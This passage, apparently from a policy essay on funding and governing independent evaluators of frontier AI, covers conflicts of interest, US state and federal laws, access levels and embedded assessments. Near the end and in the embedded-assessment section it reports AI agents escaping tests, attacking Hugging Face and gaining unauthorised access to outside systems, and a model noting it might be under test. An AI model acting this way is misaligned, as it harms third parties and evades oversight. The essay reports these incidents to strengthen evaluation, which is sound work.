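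Under the compulsory plan, evaluators would bid for each job by submitting the questions they would ask, the methods they would use and the evidence they would need. A committee whose members served fixed terms would first reject bids with inadequate methods, security or staff, then compare prices among the rest. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. The developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

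The administrator would pay the evaluator in stages, for example after data collection and on delivery of the final assessment. Payment would depend on whether certified staff had done the work and followed the approved plan. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since paying per failure would give them a reason to exaggerate.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that designates evaluators review a random sample of their work, the most consequential cases, and any that drew credible complaints, and use the results when deciding future assignments. They propose this instead of an accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat. Such reviews suit matters of judgement better than a bonus for agreement would, but they make evaluators depend on the quality of the reviewers.

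Part of the fund would be a *protected reserve* for repeat tests, incident investigations and checks on whether a developer had fixed a fault. Written rules would determine when the administrator could spend it, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test. Soviet investigators had the power to order a second opinion. The reserve would give that power to someone with no stake in the verdict, provided the rules triggered repeat tests as readily for reassuring findings as for alarming ones.

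### An example with invented numbers

Suppose three developers pay $10 million, $6 million and $4 million into a fund. The administrator sets aside $12 million of the $20 million for regular assessments and $4 million for the reserve. The remaining $4 million goes to developing shared methods, helping new evaluators, public reporting and administration. If each assessment costs $1.5 million, the fund can pay for eight regular assessments a year and two repeats from the reserve, leaving $1 million of the reserve for incidents.

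The developer that pays the most is about to release a model, and the administrator needs someone to test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Eight evaluators are on the qualified list, but three have no expertise in hacking and one sells consulting to the developer. The other four submit plans. One plan is inadequate, so the administrator picks one of the other three evaluators by lot.

The developer supplies half of the fund's income but cannot direct any of it to a particular evaluator. The chosen evaluator has a one-in-three chance in the next draw whether it reports a serious danger or gives a reassuring report. Fees therefore add nothing to *r* in the earlier inequality comparing honest and false verdicts. Under an ordinary contract, the developer could drop the evaluator, which would then lose $1.5 million a year.

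The draw also prevents shopping for a favourable report. The developer in the earlier example, which hired five evaluators in private, had a 67% chance of getting at least one report that missed a danger. If one of those evaluators is drawn by lot instead, the chance is 20%. If the administrator has a random quarter of assessments repeated by a second, equally good evaluator, the chance of missing the danger falls to 16% (0.2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2)). Repeating every assessment would lower it to 4%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because evaluators who use the same methods tend to miss the same things.

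### What a fund would not change

An evaluator's employees could still hope for jobs at the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie list this and owning shares in a developer among the conflicts that can compromise an assessor. They expect shares to be a common problem because some assessors will come from AI companies, whose staff usually have to wait before they can sell.

Developers would still control access to unreleased models unless the law required them to provide it. A developer could cooperate fully with an evaluator it liked and delay one it disliked, which would affect the quality of each evaluator's work and its record in later reviews.

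All the evaluators would depend on the same source of income. In the example, half of that income comes from one company, so all of them would lose income if that company shrank or persuaded legislators to cut the fee. No single evaluator could gain by pleasing the company, but evaluators as a group might hesitate to support measures that would seriously damage it.

### Models in other fields

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing institutions, each of which solves part of the problem.

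After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of firms that audit American public companies. Public companies and securities dealers must pay the board's fees or face legal action, and the federal securities regulator oversees its budget. The board is a precedent for legally requiring an industry to pay for oversight, but not for assigning evaluators, because each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

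In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". The firm pays whether it or the regulator appoints the expert. When the regulator appoints, the firm does not choose the expert it pays, and no pooled fund is needed. This method suits a specific concern about one firm better than routine testing. Kalkar and colleagues would adapt it for disputed findings. A panel of other evaluators would review the findings, and the reserve would pay.

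Meta's Oversight Board hears users' appeals against the company's content moderation decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years and has since added more. The trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the agreement of the trustees, who serve fixed terms. A member can therefore rule against Meta without fear of dismissal, but the board needs Meta to keep adding money to the trust.

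The Health Effects Institute studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. A regulator and the industry it regulates will often want different answers, which should make it harder for either to dominate. But the institute produces research and does not decide whether a manufacturer may sell a particular car, so an individual company has less reason to pressure it than an AI developer would have to pressure an evaluator.

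| Institution | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Main weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Public companies and securities dealers, by law | Each company hires its own auditor, whom the board inspects | The auditor still depends on the client |
| Financial Conduct Authority's skilled-person reviews | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | Suited to particular concerns, not routine tests |
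| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Not applicable: a standing board hears the cases | Needs Meta's goodwill for further funding |
| Health Effects Institute | Government and industry jointly | Committees independent of the sponsors oversee the work | Does research, not verdicts on single products |

None of these institutions both uses a pool of compulsory fees and has an outsider choose the assessor. The Gujarat experiment provides better evidence on assigning assessors, and the American accounting board on compulsory fees.

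### Recusal, contingent pay and advice

Even a well-designed fund could assign a case to someone with a personal stake in it. The usual remedy is *recusal*, or stepping aside from the case. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares.

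This rule is clear and easy to apply, but narrow. It would not cover an evaluator whose donors own shares in a developer, or one whose close friends work there. AEF-1 is also a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, so it can guide a conscientious organisation, but a developer can still hire a less careful one.

A ban on *contingent pay* prevents a client from making the fee depend on the result. Several American laws and bills now include one. Neither such a ban nor OpenAI's promise not to tie payment to results removes the evaluator's incentive to please the client in the hope of another contract.

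Some rules limit the advice and other services that an evaluator can sell to the companies it assesses. Arthur Andersen audited Enron while also earning millions in consulting fees from the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar ban on evaluators selling advice or repairs to the developers they assess. An evaluator that sold repairs would profit from finding faults and might then have to judge its own work.

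The ban has a drawback, because the people who found a weakness are often best placed to explain how to fix it. California's new law on AI auditors, AB 1405, is more flexible. Auditors must describe reasonable remedies in their reports where appropriate, but they may not audit anything they materially designed, built or operated for the client.

Neither approach fully covers Accenture's position, because a ban on advising Anthropic would still let Accenture sell Claude-based services to other companies. Regulators would need a broader test based on how much an evaluator would lose if the assessed product became less popular.

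### State laws

#### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It goes further than the earlier laws in California and New York by requiring an outside audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each such developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

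The auditor must be competent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the work but cannot tie any payment to the results. The auditor must describe in its report how it manages conflicts of interest and list any that its staff have.

Kalkar and colleagues summarise this as a requirement that auditors be "financially independent" of developers, but that overstates the auditor's independence, since the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. The act's definitions also do not explain what counts as a financial interest. The phrase clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a consulting firm's income from helping customers use the developer's model.

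The audit is also narrower than a safety test. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include following a risk framework that the developer wrote itself. This narrow scope may make the auditor's independence easier to protect, because checking whether a company followed a written procedure is simpler than judging whether a model is safe. But a developer can influence the verdict by writing a weak framework, and the auditor could then truthfully report full compliance.

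#### California

Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors into law on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must set the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028, and these must address technical expertise and conflicts of interest. The company an IVO assesses may pay it "at reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the result. The company also may not control the IVO, and the IVO may not depend on the company for its operations or management.

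No developer has to use an IVO, so one that dislikes the designated organisations can use another evaluator or none. A company audited to a recognised standard can cite the audit in a lawsuit over harm as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Connecticut's pilot programme also offers verified companies some evidentiary support in civil cases. These benefits may encourage developers to accept outside checks, but they also make a favourable report more valuable, which gives developers more reason to care who writes it.

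An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final law instead has the agency convene working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers will know the technology and may check their rivals' claims, but they share an interest in criteria that their employers can easily meet.

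The other law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an AI audit of the controls needed to comply with state law must register with the agency. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. The agency must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

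Auditors cannot take a case if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee alone does not count as such a relationship. This wording could cover a consulting firm with a large business built on the client's model, but someone would have to decide that the relationship impaired the firm's judgement.

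AB 1405 is more specific about jobs. People conducting an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept employment with the client during the audit. An auditor also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators removed this rule, so an auditor who writes a lenient report can apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

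A longer ban would have made it harder to recruit auditors, since they often have the same skills as developers' staff. But with it removed, little prevents auditors from hoping for a future job with a developer. Outsiders can't easily detect that hope because nobody has to offer or even mention a job during the audit.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a stricter system. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers by revenue and by how much they spend on AI.

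Large developers would have to retain an outside auditor every year to check that they followed their own published frameworks. The rules on financial interests are close to those in Illinois, and the developer could again pay the auditor. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face assessments by licensed IVOs, every six months according to Kalkar and colleagues.

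An IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed them. To get a licence from the Commerce Department, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report its sources of funding and revenue. The bill does not define independence, so much would depend on the department's regulations. These might be strict enough to exclude an evaluator that accepted free tokens from developers or grants from their shareholders, or loose enough to accept a consulting firm that did most of its business with developers.

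The bill would also require the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to have adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out. Evaluators would therefore lose more by giving a false reassurance, the term *L* in the inequality, and would have a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

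The penalty would still work only if someone discovered the problem. It would also leave officials much discretion, because the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether safeguards meet that standard, and an official under political pressure could use that discretion to punish or spare an evaluator.

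Developers have objected to the burden. An earlier draft, published in June, also provided for audits by licensed IVOs, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a criticism of that draft's "aggressive auditing regime". More frequent assessments would take up developers' and evaluators' time, but they have a practical purpose because a model can change a great deal between annual audits.

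### The White House accord

The White House has moved faster than the legislatures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord, without legal force, on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commitments included independent audits and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

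The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed that month to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

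Neither the September pledge, as reported, nor the December timetable defines what makes an auditor independent. A company could apparently choose a firm that sells its products, set the fee and replace the firm after a critical report. The timetable also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and the auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards are due. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who still had few standards to apply.

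The accord is still useful because it brings in outside auditors about a year before Illinois requires them, and because a public promise with a date makes it easy to see which companies have kept it. But Kalkar and colleagues think this kind of self-regulation could devalue independent verification. They would be right if customers and officials came to treat any external audit as good enough. The outcome depends largely on whether the companies disclose whom they hired and on what terms.

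### The case against outside control

#### Too few experts

A fund can choose among evaluators only if enough of them can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified and that many of them are developers' staff or contractors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois timetable allowed only about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

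Strict conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage of evaluators worse. If four organisations can perform a test and two must recuse themselves, a random draw only chooses between the remaining two, and a developer can easily get to know both. Rotation also loses the knowledge an evaluator has gained of the client, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in such fields.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers a related trade-off. Companies know the most about their own models but have a conflict of interest when they assess them. The paper recommends, among other measures, accrediting outside evaluators and brokering relationships between them and the companies. A broker leaves the developer more choice than a fund would, so it offers weaker protection, but it could help new evaluators get started while the field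 is small.

A shortage of competent auditors can also protect their independence. If the law requires every large developer to hire one, an auditor that loses a client should soon find another, so compulsory audits could reduce auditors' dependence on any one developer even without a fund. The effect would weaken if large consulting firms entered the market quickly, which the Illinois law makes fairly easy. It requires experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, so a general audit firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists.

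A protected reserve might be the best place to start, because it needs fewer people than full assignment. Developers could still choose evaluators for most tests, while an administrator paid for unannounced repeats of the most important ones. A tentative finding from Gujarat supports this approach. Back-checks there seem to have improved the work of auditors whom the factories still chose.

#### Reputation

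Evaluators have little to sell except their credibility. A developer that wants to reassure sceptical customers gains nothing from a report that nobody believes, so it may prefer a strict evaluator. METR's criticisms of Anthropic fit this argument, since they made METR's other findings more believable and Anthropic continued to work with METR. If a fund's administrator gave work to careless and careful evaluators alike, the fund might even weaken their incentive to be careful.

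Kalkar and colleagues partly answer the last point by making future assignments depend on reviews of past work. The larger problem, as in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, is that evaluators' reputations suffer only from mistakes that people discover. The banks that sold mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis also needed ratings that investors trusted. Investors trusted those ratings and learned they were wrong only when the housing market collapsed. Reputation is therefore a reasonable safeguard for tests that outsiders can soon repeat on a public product, but a poor one for judgements about rare catastrophes or about systems that only the developer can see.

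#### A captured administrator

A developer that captures the administrator of a compulsory fund may influence every assessment at once, whereas customers in an open market can still turn to other evaluators if one is captured. The administrator could skew assessments without anyone altering a report, by favouring lenient methods, putting undemanding evaluators on the committee's shortlist or deciding that a troublesome result did not meet the conditions for a repeat.

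A licensing agency has similar power. The government had officially designated the rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before 2008, but banks still shopped among them for the best rating. Designation may have made matters worse by giving investors more confidence than the ratings deserved. A government that wants a particular verdict can also use its control of licences to get it.

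Kalkar and colleagues try to limit these dangers by dividing the work. An administrator would assign and pay evaluators but would not need to see their findings, while a different group would review the quality of their work. Fixed terms, published rules and outside audits would make interference easier to notice. However, the proposal would place the administrator within the body that designates evaluators, so a government or industry that gained control of that body would also have power over the administrator. Separating the two completely would be safer but more expensive.

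The risk of capture is a good reason to divide power further and to let outsiders keep publishing their own tests. It is a weaker reason to keep the present arrangement, because the developer can already choose its evaluator without capturing anyone.

#### Who gains from the standards

Firms that sell audits have a commercial interest in laws that require them, and established firms may also benefit from standards that are costly for newcomers to meet. AB 1405 gives licensed accountants an advantage of this kind by treating them as meeting its independence rules, including those on employment, if they follow their profession's own standards. The exemption is defensible because accountants have had independence rules for much longer than AI evaluators and can lose their licences for breaking them. But those rules came from financial auditing, and an accounting firm may need outside help to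 test a model.

Evaluation organisations that call for more evaluation have the same interest. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for such organisations, nevertheless warn that a lucrative market could reduce evaluation to routine checklists. They would reserve part of the fund for new entrants and let small evaluators meet simpler quality-management requirements than large firms. These measures would make it harder for the first few firms in the market to keep others out.

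## Rules on access and publication

Even if an independent fund chose and paid every evaluator, the developer would still own the model and keep the records. METR took no fee from Anthropic, yet Anthropic could drop a planned check and redact much of the evidence. Control over access and publication can therefore keep others from discovering that a verdict is false, even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator.

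### What each kind of access can reveal

In the simplest kind of test, the evaluator sends questions to the model and reads the answers, which researchers call *black-box* access. Such tests find common failures but often miss rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A public product that receives the same request a million times would give about a hundred dangerous answers.

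A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can multiply those of an answer's tokens to find how likely the answer is, without waiting for it to appear, but still has to guess which answers to look for. In their January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues class seeing these probabilities as *grey-box* access. They put *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on the evaluator's own examples, in the same class. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

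Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because its safety training made it refuse. Testing a version without safeguards also helps, because it shows what someone could do with the model after getting past its refusals and filters, while a test of the released product measures ability and safeguards together.

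*White-box* access lets the evaluator see the model's internal activity as it runs, change that activity, and retrain the model in unusual ways. It is the best way to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers) or an ability that the model conceals in tests. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model as of January 2026. By November, the interpretability company Goodfire had agreed to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

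| Kind of access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Common failures and obvious abilities | Rare failures and concealed abilities |
| Written reasoning | Whether a model failed or refused | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Versions without safeguards | What a user could do after getting past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Weights and internal activity | Backdoors and concealed abilities | How the company's staff use the model |
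| Documents | Past incidents and weak methods behind safety claims | Events that nobody recorded |
| Staff | Unwritten practices and private doubts | Whatever employees are afraid to mention |
| Live systems | Whether safeguards work in daily use | Changes made after the test |

More of one kind of access does not always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with every training document could still miss a backdoor that white-box tests would reveal. Access can also be too brief. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and a week is usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

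Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. Level 1 gives evaluators black-box access, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without safeguards, and at least 20 business days. It might suit a minor update. Level 2, for a model with a big jump in ability, adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and fuller descriptions of the company's own tests. Level 3 adds white-box access, complete internal reports and details of the training data. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 clearly within developers' reach today.

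In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks. An evaluator with white-box access to a model could still provide little assurance about the company if the company chose which version of the model and which records to hand over.

### Assessments inside the company

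In an *embedded assessment*, outsiders work inside a developer with access to its live internal systems. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to do embedded work and so stood to benefit from the argument, but the incident supports it.

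*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to let evaluators observe training. Some behaviour appears during training and then disappears from view. In one phase of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot follow such a change and may not know it happened.

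Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and the national banking regulator keeps examiners permanently inside banks with assets above $500 billion. Those inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas AI evaluators work inside companies by invitation.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gave an early idea of the work involved. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. They studied roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, mostly using AI agents that were often unreliable. The model use cost about $400,000. They could not question the model involved, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation.

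#### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside review team "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

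OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo would send six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire would study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

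Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to independent assessment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that OpenAI has considered buying is an awkward choice to assess OpenAI.

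Critics thought the whole programme fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside the approved list approached Apollo's team, the team had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

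The promise was vague, since an ordinary employee of a large company cannot see everything. Charnock and colleagues propose a more useful standard. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and the developer would grant further requests unless it could give the evaluators a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI's pilot does not meet that standard, because OpenAI's own researchers presumably do not need permission to talk to one another.

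### Evaluators who come to share the company's outlook

Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may begin to see risks as the staff do. They learn why a safeguard was hard to build, come to like the person who built it, and may find its weaknesses easier to excuse. Nobody has measured this effect in AI evaluation, but in the experiment on forensic experts, one short meeting with a lawyer was enough to shift the experts' scores. An embedded evaluator has far more contact with the company.

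Working closely with developers puts evaluators at risk of capture, but it also makes them better at their work, as METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports showed. Removing evaluators from developers' offices would reduce that risk by limiting what they could find out.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators rotate staff between reviews, disclose personal and financial ties, and have colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the findings. They also suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators may join a company they assessed or one of its rivals. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

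Rotation and job bans have the same drawbacks in AI safety evaluation as in other audits. Review by outside colleagues seems to have fewer drawbacks, but it works only if the reviewers can see the evidence. If confidentiality rules prevent this, the reviewers must rely on the account of the people whose judgement they are supposed to check.

### Disputes over what evaluators may publish

OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors include time for the developer to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal in computer security, where early publication would help attackers. It becomes a means of control only if it has no end date or also applies to findings that no attacker could use.

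Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

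The rule on employees' statements has a legitimate purpose, because a casual remark may be wrong. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether the public learns what its staff think of its safety work. OpenAI keeps this power even though Apollo has the right to report a refusal. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's November report on the company. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White gave the same commercial reasons as McCandlish and likewise accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same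 day that these were reasons against publishing the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound. White explained in the letter why rivals should not read the report, but gave no separate reason for keeping it from a committee that would not publish it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since members of Parliament are not bound by the security rules that METR accepted. It could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report in a secure room.

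### Safeguards from the first plan to the final report

Several rules could together limit a developer's control over an assessment. Some already appear in agreements or proposals, and others would be new to AI evaluation.

Before seeing any results, the evaluator would file a test plan with someone outside the developer, setting out its questions, methods and standards of evidence. Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason, to stop anyone from quietly dropping an unwelcome measurement. The plan could change, but each change would need a date, a reason and the name of the party that asked for it. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power because METR disclosed it. With a filed plan, they would not have to rely on the evaluator to disclose such a change.

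*Access terms set outside the developer.* A regulator, or the administrator of a pooled fund, would set the minimum access for each type of assessment. The developer could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator with better access. The terms would have to let evaluators request more access, because nobody can predict everything an investigation will need. They could also allow unannounced visits, like those food and nuclear inspectors make, or visits at short notice, like those the American delegation made to Soviet hospitals in 1989.

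Binding arbitration could settle disputes over access. Suppose the evaluator asks for incident records and the developer calls them a trade secret. Under a private contract, the developer usually wins by waiting until the evaluator runs out of time. An arbitrator whom neither side could dismiss would read the records in confidence and decide within, say, ten working days whether the evaluator needed them and under what precautions. The arbitrator could also rule on disputed redactions. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover dispute resolution, but a dispute process protects an evaluator only if it can overrule the company. The arbitrator would need technical knowledge. Because the arbitrator could also become captured, their pay should come from the protected reserve described earlier rather than from the parties.

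An evaluator who can choose only between "safe" and "dangerous" may report finding no danger, even if the developer withheld the records most likely to reveal it. Soviet experts formally had a third option, "insufficient evidence", and Apollo's reports on OpenAI will likewise list questions that Apollo could not assess. This verdict changes a developer's incentives only if it has consequences. The developer has a reason to share its records if a regulator or insurer treats the verdict as a failure to show that the model is safe, but it still gains from withholding evidence if the verdict counts as a pass.

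Published reports would label each redaction with the reason for it and whether a conclusion depends on the missing material. For a review published in March 2026, METR had the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and judged the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Practice elsewhere has been looser. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission, according to Charnock and colleagues. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

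Labelling redactions by category does not prevent a developer from misusing a broad category. Amodei's proposal would let a developer redact anything commercially sensitive, though not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Almost everything about how a leading company trains its models is commercially sensitive, so someone independent would still have to see both the redacted and full versions.

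Under tiered publication, the fullest report would go to the developer's senior safety officer and board, a nearly complete one to a government body in serious cases, and a redacted one to the public. Charnock and colleagues want the public version released at least quarterly, with supporting evidence as well as conclusions. They warn that saying only that an assessment took place could create a false sense of security.

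An exit clause would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let developers commission assessments until they got a favourable one. The clause therefore suits a first trial of a new method better than an assessment that others will rely on.

A *safe harbour* is a developer's promise not to sue an evaluator for work done in good faith and within the agreed scope. The contract should also preserve the evaluator's right to report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities. Without these protections, an evaluator might soften a report to avoid a lawsuit it could not afford, even one it would win. However, a private promise cannot stop other companies or prosecutors from taking action, or oblige the developer to invite the evaluator back.

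### The European rules

The European Union has gone further than the American states in specifying what outside evaluators should receive. Developers can choose to follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign the safety chapter must have adequately qualified, independent outside evaluators assess models that pose serious risks to society. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

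The code calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, developers must also give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards and those models' written reasoning. Beyond that, the code is open to interpretation, and Charnock and colleagues offer their own reading by matching their three access levels to its terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". The code deals with selection less well than access, because the developer still chooses the evaluator.

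The AI Act gives the European Commission a separate power to evaluate a model itself. Under Article 92, it can do so when a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must adopt further rules on the detailed arrangements, including how to select the experts.

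The choice of experts and their access would then not depend on the developer's goodwill. The power suits particular investigations rather than routine testing, and it does not protect the experts from pressure by the Commission.

### Security, trade secrets and misuse

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. In the paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that deeper access might let someone reconstruct parts of it. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A version of the model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator, or someone who stole the evaluator's password, plan a cyberattack.

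Some of these dangers have already led to incidents. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believed they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in one of these tests to make it realistic, while the evaluator Irregular had meant to keep another isolated.

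These incidents support strict security for dangerous tests, but they are weak evidence for keeping such tests in-house, because they happened during the companies' internal tests. OpenAI's agents broke out of its tests and attacked Hugging Face, and models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

Companies also face legal risks. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to hand over a report that a security consultant had prepared. A developer that lets evaluators document its failures may therefore create evidence for people who sue it, while a rival that gives them no access avoids the problem. This is a strong argument for requiring assessments of every large developer, so that candid companies are not at a disadvantage, but it does little to justify hiding the failures.

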